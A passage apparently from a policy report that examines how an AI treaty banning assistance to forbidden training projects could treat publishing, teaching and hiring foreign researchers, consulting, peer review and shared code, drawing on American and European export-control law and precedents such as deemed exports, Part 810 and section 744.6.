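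Although the institution had received a licence, it went to court to establish that it had not needed one. In 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation aims to stop the spread of weapons, and it found that neither the exemption for basic research nor the one for public information covered the paper. In 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside without deciding whether such papers need a licence, because the institution already had its licence and so no longer had a legal interest in the answer. In 2018 Bromley and Maletta still described the issue as a key focus of debate in the EU.

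A licence is less restrictive than a ban, and in this case it delayed the paper only briefly. The dispute also shows that such a control can take effect late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and the manuscript had gone to a journal in the United States and to American reviewers. A treaty that names publishing should therefore state whether it also covers submitting a manuscript, giving a talk and refereeing. Editing a foreign author's manuscript raises a further problem, because sanctions law has at times treated editing as a service.

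A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin did similar work, but Nature published the team's paper in May 2012 without a comparable dispute over an export licence. If parties to an AI treaty interpreted "publishing" this differently, a method banned in one country could appear first in another. The MIRI draft's common technical body would reduce this risk by classifying research for all parties.

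### Intrusion software

In 2013 Wassenaar's members added intrusion software to their control lists. According to Kim (2021), they acted after criticism that governments were using surveillance tools from private companies for repression. The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver and control programs that break into computers undetected, as well as technology for developing such programs.

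That last part alarmed researchers who look for security flaws to fix them. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could use it, and the same explanation can be used to develop intrusion software. In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule to implement the controls in the United States. Companies and researchers sent more than 200 comments, many of them hostile. They warned that a researcher might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company or to discuss it with a foreign colleague. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the controls.

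In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure from the technology controls. A researcher no longer needs a licence to pass details of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or to analyse it with them. A second exemption covers information needed to respond to a cyberattack. The members took four years to make these changes, and the United States did not add the revised controls to its own rules until 2021.

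The original entry also had a perverse effect because of the public-domain exemption. Someone who found a flaw could publish it without a licence, but might need one to report it privately to the company that could fix it. An AI treaty that restricted private sharing but exempted published work would create the same incentive to publish a dangerous method instead of reporting it privately.

The MIRI draft avoids that problem by forbidding both, but its ban on sharing Banned Research, read literally, has no exception for warning the treaty's technical body that the cap is too high. A researcher who discovers how to train a very capable model with little compute would be the best person to give that warning. Drafters could borrow Wassenaar's solution and exempt reports to those responsible for dealing with the problem, in this case the technical body and the national authorities that enforce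 the treaty.

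## Teaching and employing foreign researchers

Most published papers escape a ban on assistance because they help nobody in particular, and a researcher who publishes one may never learn who read it. Teachers and employers can seldom make that defence, since a doctoral adviser meets the same student every week for years and an employer decides which projects a new engineer joins. Teachers and employers also pass on the practical judgement that papers leave out.

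### What a person can carry

*Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016), a study from King's College London, lists what a country needs to produce a strategically important item: equipment, materials, explicit information that can be written down, tacit knowledge that is hard to pass on except in person, and step-by-step improvements in production. Stewart applied this model to carbon fibre, a priority in China's 2011 five-year plan. Chinese firms had bought equipment abroad, taken over foreign companies and hired consultants and outside experts. When Stewart wrote, they still could not make more than small batches of anything beyond the most common industrial grades.

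A few knowledgeable people don't give a country a new industry, but they may matter more in AI, where few people have watched a very large training run fail and know which repairs worked. An engineer with that experience would probably help a foreign project much more than a new graduate would.

One of Stewart's cases shows why it is hard to judge whether education counts as assistance. A scientist known as "Dr Germ" studied in Britain, then returned to Iraq and worked on its biological weapons programme. The degree presumably helped, but many other students took similar courses and went into medicine or industry. A university could not have known which student would join a weapons programme, so it would not have assisted that programme under the International Committee of the Red Cross's test.

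### The deemed-export rule

American dual-use rules cover transfers of knowledge inside the country. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. This exclusion matters little to AI engineers, who mostly work with source code.

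Showing or describing technology to someone can be a release, even if no document changes hands. The examples in Boston College's *Key Definitions* include demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits. If a chip designer explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard in California, the law treats the explanation much like an email to the colleague's home country.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, the employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee if sending it to that person's home country would require one and no licence exception applies. The employer may therefore need a licence to show a file to an Iranian engineer but not to show the same file to a British one.

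The rule applies to tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats as well as employees. It does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents, or refugees and others with protected status. A Chinese engineer who receives a green card can then read material that would have needed a licence before.

The rules normally classify people with ties to several countries by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain. The rules treat this person as British in Britain and on visits to Germany and the United States. If a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of possible links to a missile programme, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

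American arms-export rules are stricter. Boston College explains that they treat a release as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. The engineer who moved from India to Britain would count as both Indian and British, even after giving up Indian citizenship.

Nationality is a convenient test because an employer can check it on a passport, but it is a poor guide to where knowledge will end up. A Chinese citizen who intends to stay in the United States for life may need a deemed-export licence to learn what an American citizen can learn without one, even if the American plans to join a foreign laboratory next year.

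BIS sometimes looks at a person's employer instead. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that generally can't receive American items without a licence. In the bureau's examples, an American company that hires an Indian engineer who once worked for a listed organisation needs a licence only for technology that would require one for India. If the engineer is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, however, BIS treats anything the engineer learns as a transfer to that organisation, because the engineer still works for it. The company then needs a licence even for proprietary technology that it could send to other people in India without one.

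Current employment is a more useful test than past employment for a non-assistance duty. Someone on leave from a laboratory doing forbidden work will probably go back and use what they have learned, whereas a former employee may have left for good.

A company may employ anyone with permission to work in the United States, since the rule does not regulate hiring, but it may have to keep some employees away from some projects. When a licence application needs a technology control plan, BIS expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, staff training and self-evaluation.

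### Research, teaching and the price of secrecy

Most university research needs no deemed-export licence because the United States exempts fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research can still qualify if every journal rejects the resulting paper.

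The American test is therefore more permissive than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, which depends on the purpose of the work. A university project to halve training costs could pass the American test if the team intends to publish.

The same project would lose the exemption at a company that keeps its results secret. A foreign doctoral student could work on a listed technology at a university without a licence and then need one for similar work as a summer intern. AI companies that publish less each year are therefore giving up a legal protection. The test also penalises discretion, as the original controls on intrusion software did, because a laboratory that withholds a dangerous result may need a licence to discuss it with its own foreign staff.

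American rules also exempt ordinary teaching, much of which would be unrestricted anyway because lecturers mostly explain published material. The difficult cases arise when students move from coursework to restricted projects or learn to use controlled equipment.

Even the government has had trouble working out when foreign researchers need a licence to learn how to use controlled equipment, so universities could hardly expect to find it easier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described one case in *Export Controls* (2011). The National Institutes of Health asked the Commerce Department when such licences were required and, on the department's advice, applied for 37. The department spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the institutes that they no longer needed to apply, although the definition of "use" had not changed.

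### Few licences and fewer refusals

Older figures suggest that the rule affected only a small share of foreign engineers and scientists. GAO found that between fiscal years 2004 and 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million specialty-occupation visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. In the same period, the Commerce Department issued deemed-export licences covering 3,178 people from those countries, about three for every thousand visas.

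Most engineers never work with listed technology, so that gap does not prove that employers were breaking the rule. But GAO thought that some employers, especially smaller companies, might not know about it. The department had also cut the number of overseas visa applications it screened for possible unlicensed transfers from 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009. Although the control applied to thousands of workplaces, the department fined only 14 companies over the six years, for a total of about $2.3 million.

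In 2020 BIS denied three out of 482 licences to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals, or about 0.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). The low rate might mean that officials approve almost anything, or that employers don't apply when they expect a refusal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the second point about ordinary exports to China, and it probably holds for employment too. A company that doubts it will get a licence can hire someone else or move the engineer to another project, and neither choice appears in the statistics.

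Delay may discourage employers more than refusal does. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process a licence of any kind in 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023. That is a long time for a research team to wait before giving a new colleague access to its code.

Official reviews have long disagreed about how to balance these costs against security. In 2007 the government's Deemed Export Advisory Committee concluded that the controls could significantly strengthen national security by keeping advanced civilian technology away from foreign militaries and terrorists. GAO cited that finding but added that the controls impose costs on American companies and universities that their overseas competitors avoid. An earlier GAO report on universities, also titled *Export Controls*, said that foreign students and scholars had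 contributed substantially to American research. It also cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". It is hard to say how strict the rule should be if nobody can estimate the harm from that access.

### The exception for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States introduced a rule restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips, the machines for making them and related technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed licence applications for the newly listed items with a presumption of denial. But the rule let American companies share the related technology and source code with Chinese nationals in the United States without a deemed-export licence.

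A company could therefore teach a Chinese engineer in Texas how to design a chip that it could not sell to China. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned in its *Management Alert* (2023) that the exception might let controlled knowledge reach China's military, and that BIS did not check whether companies' internal safeguards worked.

BIS had made the exception deliberately, after talks with the National Security Council and with clearance from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Its officials explained in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024) that they thought access to foreign talent benefited national security more than unlawful transfers by Chinese employees would harm it. They also thought companies had good reasons of their own to guard valuable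 designs.

After the auditors' warning, BIS asked for public comments, most of which supported the exception. Commenters said that a licence requirement would hamper recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt their planning. BIS kept the exception, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General pointed out that the comments mostly addressed whether to require licences, not whether to reduce the risk in some other way. BIS eventually agreed to do more about the risk and planned further outreach to companies, although it still had no programme for assessing their safeguards.

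In June 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still excluded deemed exports from its controls on chipmaking equipment and related technology. Despite this exclusion, an engineer who moves back to Shanghai and explains a controlled design to a new employer may have made an illegal export.

The rules are looser still for general AI training methods, which the chip controls do not cover. A frontier laboratory can usually show these methods to a foreign employee without a licence, but when it sponsors certain work visas, it must still consider whether a licence is required. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that the visa petition form requires an employer to certify whether the job will involve technology that needs a licence to share with that person.

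### Vetting people before they arrive

Bromley and Maletta found in 2018 that EU member states, despite sharing one dual-use regulation, differed on whether to control "deemed exports", which means sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country. European companies that use American technology also have to follow American re-export rules, so they may need to track their employees' nationalities even where their own government doesn't require it.

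A government can instead decide who may enter a sensitive course or laboratory. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) vets foreign students in this way. Bromley and Maletta recommend visa screening and self-regulation by universities as complements to export controls.

Vetting spares teachers from deciding before each seminar whether a new topic needs a licence. It also lets officials use intelligence about an applicant's employer or funding that a university would not have. But officials decide before the student starts, when they know least about what the student will learn. A student admitted to study computer vision might switch to large-scale training two years later. A vetting scheme for AI would therefore need a second check when a student changes subject or joins a restricted project.

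### Two disputes over foreign students

The United States prosecuted J. Reece Roth, a professor in Tennessee, for giving Chinese and Iranian students access to Air Force drone research. The case arose under arms-export law rather than the dual-use rules that cover AI chips, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a professor of machine learning, whose subject is mostly civilian and mostly not on export-control lists.

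The case still helps to distinguish an export offence from assistance. The offence depends on whether the information was controlled, whether the students were foreign and whether the professor had permission. It does not require that the students used the research or that a foreign weapons programme benefited. A tribunal applying a non-assistance duty would have to consider both questions, and also decide whether the professor's conduct counted as the state's. A government that prosecutes someone for an unauthorised transfer has a good answer if another country accuses it of assisting, because it can cite the prosecution as an effort to prevent the help.

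The other dispute began with Security Council Resolution 1737, on Iran's nuclear programme, which contained a clause on the specialised teaching of Iranian nationals. The Dutch government tried to carry out this obligation with a ban that excluded people on the basis of nationality. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the ban was discriminatory.

An AI treaty could produce the same conflict. If it forbade teaching Banned Research to anyone who works for a non-party's secret project, a ministry might find it easiest to exclude every student from that state, including refugees from its government and people who plan never to return. A court could reasonably ask why officials had not examined individual applicants, restricted only the dangerous courses or looked at who was paying the fees. Individual vetting costs more and will miss some people, but it is easier to defend and fits the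 purpose of the duty better.

Governments disagree about whether Resolution 1737 returned to force in September 2025. The dispute affects universities because a state that accepts the return has to consider the teaching clause again, while one that rejects it can treat the same course as unrestricted. If an AI treaty allows restrictions to lapse and return, its drafters should specify who decides whether they have returned.

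### Four AI cases

If a treaty uses only general verbs such as "assist", teaching or employing a foreign researcher puts the state in breach only if the act passes the same three tests as other help: significant contribution, knowledge and state responsibility.

An open online course almost certainly fails the first two. If a lecturer explains gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's settings, to a hundred thousand people, one of them may work on a forbidden project, but that project's staff will already know the subject. Even an advanced course usually resembles a textbook more than a team of visiting engineers. The most likely exception is a course that reveals unpublished methods for very large training runs, and posting such a course online is much the same as publishing a paper.

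Doctoral supervision is more likely to count as prohibited assistance. A good adviser spends years correcting a student's experiments and teaching judgement that no paper contains. Whether this contributes to forbidden work depends mostly on the topic and the student's ties. For example, a student might be on leave from a foreign laboratory that has announced a training run above the treaty's cap. The student's thesis is about keeping runs of that size stable, and the laboratory pays the fees. The adviser can foresee that the laboratory will use the work, which would probably help it a good deal. If the adviser works for a government laboratory, or if the ministry knowingly arranged the placement, the state may well be in breach of its duty.

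Without such ties, the link is much weaker. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor requires the forbidden activity to be under way or imminent, and a new doctoral student may not finish for five years. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result will fall by a factor of about 240 in that time. Much of what the adviser taught in the first year will be out of date by then, though the student will still be able to design a good experiment.

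A foreign engineer hired by a frontier laboratory initially helps the host, and if the host's research is lawful, nobody has yet assisted a forbidden project. The deemed-export rule still treats the first briefing as an export because the engineer could later take the knowledge abroad. Under a duty with a contribution test, the briefing would count as assistance only if the employer knew that the engineer was passing information to a forbidden project or was about to join one.

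If the host laboratory is doing the forbidden work, the engineer's home state may be the one accused of assistance. Suppose a hundred researchers leave a party to the treaty to work for a project in a non-party. Their government has not assisted the project merely by letting them go. It would have assisted if it had seconded them, paid their salaries or told a national laboratory to release them for the project. Whether it must try to stop private recruitment depends on whether the treaty also requires parties to prevent private help. The MIRI draft does not clearly require this for work abroad.

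Foreign researchers returning home are the hardest case to regulate. They may carry years of experience, but their departure is not an act of the host state. People generally have a right to leave a country, and a government that stopped foreign engineers from leaving because of what they knew would soon struggle to recruit them. It can more easily control what happens before and after they move. A laboratory can limit access to its most sensitive methods, and a contract can forbid departing employees to disclose them. A treaty could also require a waiting period before someone moves from restricted research to a laboratory outside the treaty. If methods improve threefold a year, an employee who waits twelve months arrives with techniques roughly a factor of three behind the frontier.

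| Act | American dual-use rules | Treaty with general verbs | MIRI draft, if the subject is Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open online course | Free if the material is published | Almost never assistance | Forbidden as teaching and publishing |
| Supervising a doctorate | Usually free if the team intends to publish | Depends on the topic and the student's ties | Forbidden, whatever the student's nationality |
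| Hiring into a frontier laboratory | Usually free for general training methods | Not assistance without a known link to forbidden work | Forbidden if the job involves Banned Research |
| Returning home | Travel is free, but passing on controlled technology may need a licence | Not the host state's act | Travel not mentioned |

The MIRI draft bans the research no matter who does it, so a government would have to vet projects first. It would have to vet people mainly when they would work on research that the treaty still allows but is meant to keep from spreading.

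### Whether openness is worth the leaks

Defenders of open hiring argue that the host gains more from foreign researchers than it loses when a few of them leave or pass on secrets. BIS relied on this argument when it exempted Chinese engineers from the chip licences.

In a race between countries, there is a strong argument for hiring foreign researchers even if some later join a rival. Suppose that a laboratory hires a hundred and ten leave for a rival. The laboratory has had years of work from all hundred and keeps ninety. If it had refused to hire them, the rival might have employed many more than ten from the start. What the ten take with them could still outweigh these gains if it is very valuable, such as the method that made the laboratory's best model work. This favours tight control of a few secrets over a general barrier to foreign staff.

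The argument is made more confidently than the evidence supports. BIS judged that the benefits were greater, but the inspector general explicitly did not assess that judgement. Public commenters described how licensing would burden employers but said little about how leaks might harm the country. Without a way to check companies' safeguards, BIS could not know how much was leaking. The auditors' narrower complaint therefore seems right even if BIS was right about licences, because an agency can welcome foreign engineers and still inspect how a company protects its designs.

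Under a treaty that restricts AI research, faster progress at home no longer counts as a gain, as it would in a race, because the parties have agreed to slow down. A state also cannot excuse helping a forbidden project by showing that it gained more knowledge than it gave away, because the duty concerns what the project received.

Hiring foreigners can still serve the treaty's purpose, because an engineer employed on permitted work in a member state is unavailable to a secret project outside the treaty. Parties would have good reason to recruit such people, offer them permanent residence and employ them in laboratories that inspectors can visit. A rule that excluded them by nationality would leave more of them available to the projects the treaty is meant to stop.

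## Consulting for foreign developers

A developer usually hires a consultant to help with a particular project, whereas a foreign student may never work on a forbidden one. Suppose that an American engineer with experience of very large training runs spends two weeks at a company abroad and finds out why its run of 10^25 FLOP keeps failing. She knows who the client is because it pays her, what the work is because the contract describes it, and how big the run is because she has read the logs. She also brings experience that the client could not get from papers, which is presumably why it hired her.

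If a treaty capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP and forbade parties to assist larger ones, the consultant's advice would count as assistance on almost any reading, because it contributes significantly to the run and she knows it does. As with other private help, whether her government is responsible depends on whether it sent her or neglected a duty to prevent such work.

A client can deliberately hide the purpose of a consultant's work. For example, a front company could hire ten consultants to fix one component each and tell none of them what the whole system is for.

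### Know-how that papers leave out

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories. Even the designers' elaborate computer programs simplified the physics, so someone had to judge when to trust the results. New designers learned that judgement over years of work beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing stopped and the last designers died, part of the ability to make nuclear weapons would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

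They also looked at how long it took to copy the bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years, and the Soviet Union took four, even with Klaus Fuchs's description. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war, but it still took more than five years to get from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in October 1952. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium with less money than the Americans had, so missing know-how accounts for only some of the time.

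An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s supports the opposite view. A few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets tried to design a bomb from public sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable. But they never had to build the bomb, which requires much of the unwritten skill.

Most machine-learning judgement is easier to acquire alone, because any team with published code and some chips can test ideas within a day. A consultant might save such a team a few days.

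The largest runs are more like nuclear tests, because they are rare and expensive. On 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month. A consultant who prevents one failure at the halfway point saves about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour. That seems a significant contribution. The consultant's know-how probably also goes out of date faster than a bomb designer's, since training methods change every year and the basic design of a fission bomb has stayed the same. So MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding probably holds for people who have recently worked on frontier runs, and much less for machine-learning consultants in general.

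### Assistance to foreign nuclear programmes

An export-control list is a poor tool for regulating consultants because their work may not involve anything on it. A few laws instead regulate what consultants do.

The US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad unless the Secretary of Energy has authorised it. The rule that implements this ban, Part 810, is titled "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities". According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, the rule covers activities including reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water, and a covered transfer can consist of knowledge and expertise alone. Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls*, a guide for its researchers, explicitly mentions consulting.

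The rule has two kinds of permission. A general authorisation covers categories of help that the Secretary has already decided do not harm American interests, so nobody has to apply for it. It covers much ordinary reactor work for approved destinations, which include France and Japan but not China. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* limits it to work that involves no sensitive nuclear technology or assistance. For everything else within the rule, the helper must apply for a specific authorisation, and this includes help with enrichment or reprocessing, even for a French client.

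Part 810 does not cover public information or the results of fundamental research. Before the rule was revised in 2015, it covered public information but generally authorised it. The revision was the first thorough one since 1986, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015). The National Law Review describes the revised rule as covering only nonpublic technology. The change made little practical difference to someone mailing a reactor textbook abroad, but it made clear that the textbook needed no authorisation at all. A consultant who uses the same textbook to help a client work out which design suits its site is also passing on her own judgement, which is not public information.

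Prosecutors have used the law against consulting. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and American citizen, recruited experts in the United States to give advice on reactors and fuel to China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company that was building power stations. He had no authorisation to do so. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence.

Governments could adopt the same two levels for AI, but they should sort the help mainly by subject rather than destination. Since the MIRI draft applies to allies too, a general authorisation for work in France would be a loophole. Governments could instead grant a general authorisation for help with training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft allows without advance approval, and require an application for help with anything nearer the cap.

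### The rule on US persons

Section 744.6 of the American dual-use regulations depends even less on items. Under this section, "U.S. persons" may not "support" certain activities without a licence from BIS. "U.S. persons" are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, people with refugee or similar protection, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States.

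eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* gives the text in force in August 2026. Support includes moving foreign-made goods between foreign countries, but for a consultant the important words are "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed activities. These are work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons, the building of plants for certain chemical precursors, and military intelligence. Help with chemical or biological weapons needs a licence anywhere in the world, while the other prohibitions depend on the country. The one on military intelligence covers China and Russia, among others.

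BIS can regulate conduct in this way because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control the activities of US persons as well as exports. BIS added military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). It proposed to cover ordinary military users in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but the August 2026 text does not contain that change. An American who helps a Chinese army supply unit train a logistics model might therefore not be supporting a listed activity, although the separate rules on arms exports could still apply.

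BIS must refuse a licence for help with weapons if the help would make a material contribution. Applications to help military intelligence face a presumption of denial. The section expressly exempts published information from its rules on chip plants, but not from its general prohibitions. So a consultant who explains published papers to a missile programme may well need a licence, even though anyone may post the papers.

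In October 2022 BIS used this section against China's chip industry. It informed all US persons that certain work for plants making advanced chips in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. They now needed a licence to ship equipment to those plants, to arrange a shipment or to service machines already there, even if none of the items involved were American.

Companies reacted within days. The Dutch firm ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to find out whether they could keep their jobs. Some left, but Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC, stayed and eventually gave up his American citizenship.

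BIS narrowed the rule a year later, partly to avoid unintended effects, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. The rule no longer covers clerical work such as preparing shipping documents. It also exempts Americans who work for a company based in the United States or in a country on a list of mostly friendly ones, as long as the company does not have a majority owner based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Because the exemption depends on the employer, the rule lets an American freelancer service a machine in a Chinese plant for a Dutch company without a licence, but requires one for the same job for a Chinese company.

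The episode is good evidence that a rule that applies to individuals can change behaviour quickly, because people fear prison more than companies fear fines, and many stop work. The amount of know-how China lost is harder to judge, because the United States restricted the sale of chipmaking machines in the same week and nobody can separate the effects of the two measures.

### The European version

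Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers technical assistance itself. A provider needs authorisation if a national authority has told it that the listed items it is helping with are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who knows of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether authorisation is needed. The article applies to advice sent from the EU, to EU residents working abroad, and to help given to foreign residents visiting the EU. A training course in Munich for a visiting client is therefore covered, as is a trip to train the client abroad.

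The article exempts public-domain information, basic scientific research and help to residents of a few close partner countries, such as Japan and the United States. Its greater limit for AI is that it covers only assistance related to items on the EU's control list. Member states may extend it to unlisted dual-use items, but even then the assistance must have a weapons or military purpose.

| | Part 810 | Section 744.6, general prohibitions | EU Article 8 |
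|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the help under the rule | Its subject is a covered nuclear activity | The helper knows it may benefit a listed weapons or military-intelligence activity | It concerns a listed item, and the provider knows or has been told of a weapons or military use |
| Must a listed item be involved? | No | No | Yes, unless a member state has gone further |
| Public information | Outside the rule | No express exemption | Exempt |

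Of the three laws, Part 810 is the most similar to an AI treaty that bans a kind of research regardless of its purpose. Under Part 810, an engineer who helps with reprocessing needs permission even if she is sure that the plutonium will go into a power station. Under the other two laws, she normally would not need permission if she were sure of this.

### The statement of 13 May 2025

BIS applied section 744.6 to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Most of the document concerns chips and the data centres that rent them out, but it also covers support by US persons. They may need a licence if they provide any support, or perform any contract, service or employment, knowing that this "will be used for or may assist the training of AI models" for parties headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo,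 such as China.

This is probably the closest thing in current law to a non-assistance duty for AI. It covers the engineer with the failing run even if she brings no document, uses no American chip and discusses nothing on a control list. It applies whether she is in Singapore or Shanghai, because it depends on where the client is headquartered. Her help only has to be of a kind that "may assist" the training, which is a lower standard than the ICRC's significant contribution.

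The large difference is that the licence requirement arises only if she knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement would not stop her from helping a Chinese company train a model for online shopping, even one a hundred times over a treaty cap. In *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent summarised the statement as also covering models for surveillance, but BIS did not name surveillance.

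How much the statement covers depends on the word "knowledge". In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, stressed when the statement came out. People may not avoid knowledge by declining to look. Suppose that the client sells general-purpose models to anyone in China who pays, and the engineer has read that the army buys such models. The question is then whether there is a high probability that military intelligence will use this client's model.

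BIS could argue that any model near the frontier meets the condition about military intelligence, since an intelligence service would want the best model available and a Chinese company could hardly refuse to supply it. Nearly all American help with large Chinese training runs would then need a licence. The engineer's lawyer could reply that if BIS had wanted a flat rule about Chinese developers, it would have written one, and that a model's general usefulness is not evidence about a particular customer. The lawyer's reading fits the text better, because otherwise the condition about military intelligence would add nothing. But few consultants would want to test that reading in court, so the statement probably deters some work that it doesn't forbid.

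The statement also warns foreign companies that BIS may put them on the Entity List for training such models even if they have broken no American rule. Treaty parties could likewise cut off supplies to a developer in a non-party state, even though the developer has breached nothing.

The statement's legal basis was intact in August 2026, when section 744.6 still defined support the same way. The status of the statement itself is less certain. BIS issued it as guidance on existing rules on the same day that it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2026, BIS replaced part of the guidance on data centres with a binding rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in that rule mentions neither the statement nor any new limit on consulting. Even if BIS withdrew the statement, an American who knowingly helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model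 would still need a licence, because the regulation itself requires one.

### Reviewers and editors

A journal referee also gives expert advice to an identified author, without pay and usually anonymously. If consulting counts as assistance, does a referee's report count too?

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions, and Congress has exempted "information and informational materials" from most of them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that publishes many journals, asked OFAC how the sanctions on Iran affected papers by Iranian authors. In September 2003 OFAC answered that the IEEE could publish a finished manuscript but needed a licence to improve one, because reordering paragraphs or correcting grammar would be a service to someone in Iran.

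Scientists and publishers protested. In April 2004 OFAC accepted that the IEEE's peer review and copy-editing needed no licence. Publishers and writers still sued that autumn, because the ruling left it unclear whether other kinds of editing needed one. In December OFAC issued a general licence for ordinary publishing work with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The licence covered work with those countries' universities but not with their governments.

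OFAC's first answer was harsh but had some logic. A referee who spots an error in a proof has helped the author, perhaps considerably. Refereeing differs from consulting because the journal will publish the result, so the author gains little that other readers do not. This distinction fails if the journal rejects the paper, because the author then keeps expert advice on a method that nobody else has seen.

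A similar dispute arose in AI in March 2026, when NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, told authors that it could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under American sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that also covers other lists, which include many more Chinese companies and universities. Chinese scientific bodies protested, and researchers threatened a boycott. The organisers apologised and narrowed the restriction, saying that the link had covered more institutions than the law required.

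A treaty that bans assistance only in general terms would rarely cover a referee's report, because the referee seldom knows of a forbidden project. The MIRI draft doesn't require such knowledge, so it would forbid reviewing a paper on a Banned method as well as publishing it. A treaty with this rule would need to let referees report such a paper to the authorities, because they will often be the first outsiders to read it.

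### Bug fixes in shared code

Developers in rival countries train models with many of the same free programs. Suppose an engineer in a member state fixes a bug in one of these programs, and a forbidden project abroad downloads the new version the next day. Her fix helps the project along with everyone else who uses the program, just as a published paper helps all its readers. If she did not know about the project, she has not assisted it as the treaty defines assistance.

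The conversation around a fix can be closer to consulting. The project's staff might report that training stalls when they use more than 30,000 chips, and the engineer might ask for their logs, suggest settings and write a patch for their machines. She now knows who the user is and the scale of the work, and she has helped them directly even though the patch is public. Drafters who want to preserve shared software could allow anyone to release code to the public but apply the consulting rules to support for an identified user.

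Sanctions have already affected such projects. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project, which develops the core of a free operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers for legal compliance reasons. They could still read and copy the code, but they lost their recognised role in deciding what went into it. An AI project could likewise keep its code public while ending close cooperation with some developers, but the people it removes may be the ones who know how to repair their part.

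### AI models as advisers

A foreign developer can also consult an AI model. If an engineer pastes in the logs of a failing run and the model finds the fault, that may help the developer as much as the consultant's two weeks did. A model has no legal duties, so any assistance it gives is the act of the company that runs it.

That company often knows much less than a consultant would. Its staff don't read most conversations, and the customer may use a false name. Under the ICRC's test, a company that serves millions of people has not knowingly helped the one who works on a secret project. It has a weaker defence if it signed a contract with a developer that had announced a forbidden run, or if its monitoring flagged the account and the company did nothing. The American rule against deliberate ignorance would be useful in a treaty, since a provider could otherwise protect itself by monitoring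 less.

American export law long did not restrict this kind of help. BIS held that no export occurred when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

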